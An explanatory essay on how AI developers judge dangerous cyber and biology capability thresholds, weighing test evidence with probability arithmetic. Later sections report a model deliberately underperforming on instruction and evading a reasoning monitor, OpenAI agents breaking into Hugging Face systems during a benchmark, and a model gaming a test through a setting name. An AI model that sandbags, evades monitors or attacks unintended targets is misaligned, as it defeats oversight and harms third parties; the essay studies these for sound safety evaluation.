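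This definition doesn't include a test score. To rate a model, OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, which can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or a laboratory study. The group then uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

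Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model meets the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy instead calls for developers to argue convincingly that their safeguards keep the risk low.

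Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests as part of a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. All three companies therefore leave the final decision to people, who can decide how much weight to give a contest score.

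### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical.

A year earlier, capture-the-flag scores were still informative. GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold. But by the time it tested Astra, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because leading models had saturated it. Its evidence about Astra instead ranged from benchmarks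 to attacks on real products.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol (rated High) | GPT-6 Astra (rated Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacks known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Attacks newer browser flaws | 5.5% | 39% |
| SRE-Bench | Works out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88% |
| Sandbox Bench | Solves CTF-style challenges based on real flaws | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
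| Expert-led tests | Attacks a current browser and operating system | – | Working attacks on both |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI built the set of newer flaws because it suspected this kind of contamination.

The expert-led tests most closely match the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of the operating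 system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI says it based the rating on both the benchmarks and the expert tests, but the rating would be hard to justify without the expert tests. None of the benchmarks in the table shows that a model can break into a well-protected product from start to finish. The expert tests do, but OpenAI describes only two such targets, and the threshold requires "many". Astra also failed to break into Irregular's fully hardened targets. A more sceptical reviewer could have rated Astra High from the same results. OpenAI made the cautious choice, and its framework allows for that kind of judgement.

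### What a pass and a failure are worth

Nearly any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack should be able to solve ordinary capture-the-flag puzzles, but many models that couldn't carry one out can solve them too. Failing such a contest is therefore good evidence that a model can't carry out a serious attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain contest 95% of the time, and a harmless one 40% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 19 of the 20 dangerous ones would pass, and so would 32 of the 80 harmless ones. Dangerous models would account for 19 of the 51 passes, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 37%. Only one of the 49 models that fail would be dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability to about 2%.

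The same calculation is quicker with odds. The developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a failure divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

While models were weak, their failures on tests were useful evidence that they were not dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI could still say that, in its tests, even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. As models improve, fewer of them fail. If dangerous models pass 99% of the time and harmless ones 90%, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 22%. Once every model passes, that probability stays at 20% and the developer learns nothing from the test.

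Adding more easy contests doesn't help much. If two contests with the original pass rates were independent, passing both would raise the probability to 59%. But they are unlikely to be independent. A harmless model that passes one contest because nobody is defending the target will probably pass the next for the same reason.

On a very hard test, a pass is more informative than a failure. If a dangerous model passes half the time and a harmless one passes 2% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 11%. OpenAI's test of attacking a current browser resembles this kind of test, since a model that can't threaten well-protected systems would rarely succeed. A developer can use an easy contest to clear weak models with little effort, then have experts examine the ones that pass.

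All these figures are assumptions. Nobody knows the real pass rate of dangerous models, because developers have too few confirmed examples to measure it. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The best-known contest-like test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI uses 322 of its questions. Each describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would earn credit once in 16 attempts on a question with four statements, and about once in 1,000 on a question with ten.

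Thirty-six virologists averaged 22% on the test. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the others, and Astra scored 56%. OpenAI used three other written tests to decide whether Astra had High capability in biology.

| Test | Threshold, based on experts | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 56% | 63% |
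| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Whether Astra reached the threshold on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge depends entirely on how its refusals are counted. OpenAI counts them as correct because a model may know an answer that its safety training stops it from giving. The resulting score of 90% is an upper limit, since Astra may not have known all the answers it withheld. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. But OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, so passing them adds little evidence.

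OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps novices, but these tests compare the model's own answers with those of experts. OpenAI connects the two by hypothesizing that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, including troubleshooting. A model that is good at troubleshooting could remove part of that obstacle, as long as the novice can describe the problem accurately and carry out the advice.

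The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices but was too small to rule one out, so it doesn't prove that the virology test is misleading. The trial still shows that a high score on written questions isn't enough to establish what a novice could do in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

The evidence is thinner for the higher thresholds. OpenAI has four tests for the Critical level in biology, mostly of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, and Astra fell short on all of them. OpenAI says it had difficulty deciding what score should count as a warning on most of these tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Because the tests are hard, a dangerous model might fail them too. Tests can also have simpler design flaws. In an older test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had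 to pick out working proteins without being told that each set of five contained exactly one. Some versions of the model inferred this from a software setting whose name included "single_true".

Anthropic has used more human evidence for its higher threshold. *CB Threat Models* summarises the assessment of Mythos Preview, in which specialists probed the model and trial participants used it to plan a biological catastrophe. Expert graders found no plan that was both credible and much improved by the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty".

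An article on gentic.news argues that thresholds like this one are biased towards a verdict of "not crossed". If no test can show that a model matches a world-leading specialist, a developer that waits for a demonstration may never get one. This is a good criticism, but the bias had limited practical effect for Mythos 5. According to the article, Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon even though it thought the model had crossed only the lower threshold.

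### Overstated and understated danger

Contest-like tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Capture-the-flag puzzles have no defenders, and written biology questions need no laboratory skill, equipment or supplies. If a plot has five stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% raises the overall chance to only 9 in 100,000. The model's skill at that stage therefore doesn't mean the plot would probably succeed. But the model still makes success nine times as likely, which matters if many people try.

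Test results can also make a model look safer than it is. If OpenAI had stopped its browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better prompts, tools or training methods. This can happen quickly. In RAND's retest, an agent solved challenges that had defeated nearly everyone using chatbots. David Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise.

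Testers sometimes miss much simpler ways to improve a model's performance. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 didn't let the model reason step by step or choose the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability.

A model could even hide its ability on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it has hidden its ability in real tests.

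Both criticisms can be true of the same test, and they don't cancel out. Leaving out defenders and laboratory work lets more harmless models pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of danger. Failure also becomes weaker evidence of safety if the testers don't bring out a model's full ability, because more dangerous models then fail. In the earlier example, suppose poor testing lowers a dangerous model's chance of passing from 95% to 60%, while harmless models still pass 40% of the time. The chance that a failing model is dangerous then rises from 2% to 14%. The argument that failing an easy contest shows that a model is safe therefore depends on thorough testing.

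### Remedies and their costs

An earlier warning level gives a developer time to prepare before a model reaches the real threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards should already start when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. The gentic.news article favours intermediate levels because they would make readings of the evidence more cautious. The main drawback is false alarms. If passing the easy contest in the earlier example triggered a warning, it would flag 19 of the 20 dangerous models and 32 harmless ones. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the warning led only to more tests, but a serious problem if it delayed every release.

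Adding active defenders to cybersecurity tests would make a pass more meaningful, because models could no longer pass by succeeding only on unmonitored systems. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND recommend this but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. The results also depend on how good the defenders are, so a developer can't easily compare a model that faced a strong team with one that later faced a weaker team. In biology, tests leave out the need for physical skill and supplies, which adding defenders would not address.

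Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the lower biology thresholds describe, but they are slow, need many participants, and their results can be out of date by the time they appear. Researchers also can't ask people to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

Monitoring models in use can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting the ExploitGym benchmark. Astra wasn't involved, so the model responsible was one that OpenAI had not rated Critical. An ExploitGym score measures whether a model can attack the intended target, so it would not have revealed that the agents might attack someone else. OpenAI describes a less serious case involving the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. During limited internal use, staff saw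 unwanted behaviour that the usual tests had missed. They paused use of the model, wrote new tests based on what they had seen and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

Monitoring finds a problem only after it has begun. It also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it watches. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work, which will sometimes turn out to be harmless.

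The last option is to apply safeguards by default whenever a developer can't rule out danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published more than three weeks before the final rating, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It immediately tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused any internal use of the model that didn't meet the new rules. These steps were less drastic than what the framework requires for a model that is definitely Critical, which is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework.

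Anthropic has taken a similar approach to AI that automates AI research. It found that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, so it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed it. Writing a report takes staff time but doesn't restrict users.

Whether stronger safeguards are worth applying by default depends on how the burden they impose compares with the harm they would prevent. If they would completely prevent a harm 20 times as great as that burden, they are worth having when the chance of the harm without them is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If a dangerous model would certainly cause the harm, the developer in the earlier example should add the safeguards after a pass, when the chance that the model is dangerous is 37%, and leave them out after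 a failure, when it is 2%. If the harm is 100 times as great as the burden, the threshold falls to 1%, so the developer should add them whatever the result. For the harms in OpenAI's framework, which start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, the result of an easy contest may often make no difference to the decision.

Astra's safeguards slowed OpenAI's work and limited what users could do with the model. OpenAI delayed some of the model's development and its release, and held back a large training run for a later version until 28 August. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI said the version released in September would review code and help repair flaws, but would not write a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real. Security teams use such attacks to decide which flaws to fix first, and most teams had to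 wait for OpenAI to widen access.
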